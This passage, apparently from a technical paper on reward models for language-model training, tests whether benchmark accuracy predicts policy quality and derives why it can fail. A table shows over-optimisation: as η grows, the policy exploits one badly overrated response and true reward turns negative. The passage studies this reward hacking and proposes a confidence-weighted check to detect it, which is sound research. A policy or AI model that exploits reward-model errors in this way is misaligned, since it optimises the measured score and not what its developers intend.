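The same experiments offer a small test of whether benchmark accuracy is a good guide for choosing a reward model. RewardBench correctly predicts that the anchored models will do better than the baselines in best-of-N selection, but it ranks the baselines incorrectly for PPO. The Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares has the lowest accuracy of the three, at 71.7%, but doesn't show the rapid decline of the Gaussian model (73.2%) and the majority-label model (75.9%). PPE-P ranks these three correctly for PPO, but it ranks the model with DeepSeek-Flash anchors below the Bradley–Terry model, even though the anchored model leads to the better policy. Six reward models from one dataset are far too few for a reliable correlation.

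A short calculation shows why accuracy can fail as a predictor. Take the penalised policy π ∝ π₀·exp(η·r̂) again and let η increase, which weakens the penalty. The average true reward then changes at the rate

½ · E[ (r̂₁ − r̂₂)·(r*₁ − r*₂) ],

where the expectation is over pairs of responses to the same prompt from the current policy. A pair that the reward model orders correctly contributes a positive amount, and a pair in the wrong order contributes a negative one. Accuracy records only the signs. If every estimated gap shrinks by a factor of 100, accuracy stays the same, but the policy needs 100 times as large an η to change as much. One serious error can also outweigh many small successes.

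The formula is also the best argument for continuing to measure accuracy, provided the test pairs come from the policy being trained. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, the estimates were exact except for one badly overrated response in 10,000. The next table gives the reward model's accuracy on fresh pairs from the policy, excluding ties.

| η | Average true reward | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
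| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 99.98% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.5 | −1.44 | 9% |

On a fixed test set from the reference policy, the model's accuracy would stay at 99.98% throughout. Accuracy does drop on fresh pairs, but it is still 73% at η = 1, where the true reward is already falling. A developer who collects human labels on these pairs can detect the problem more clearly by multiplying each estimated gap, r̂₁ − r̂₂, by C − ½ and averaging the results. This average gives more weight to confident mistakes, and in the example it is clearly negative at η = 1.
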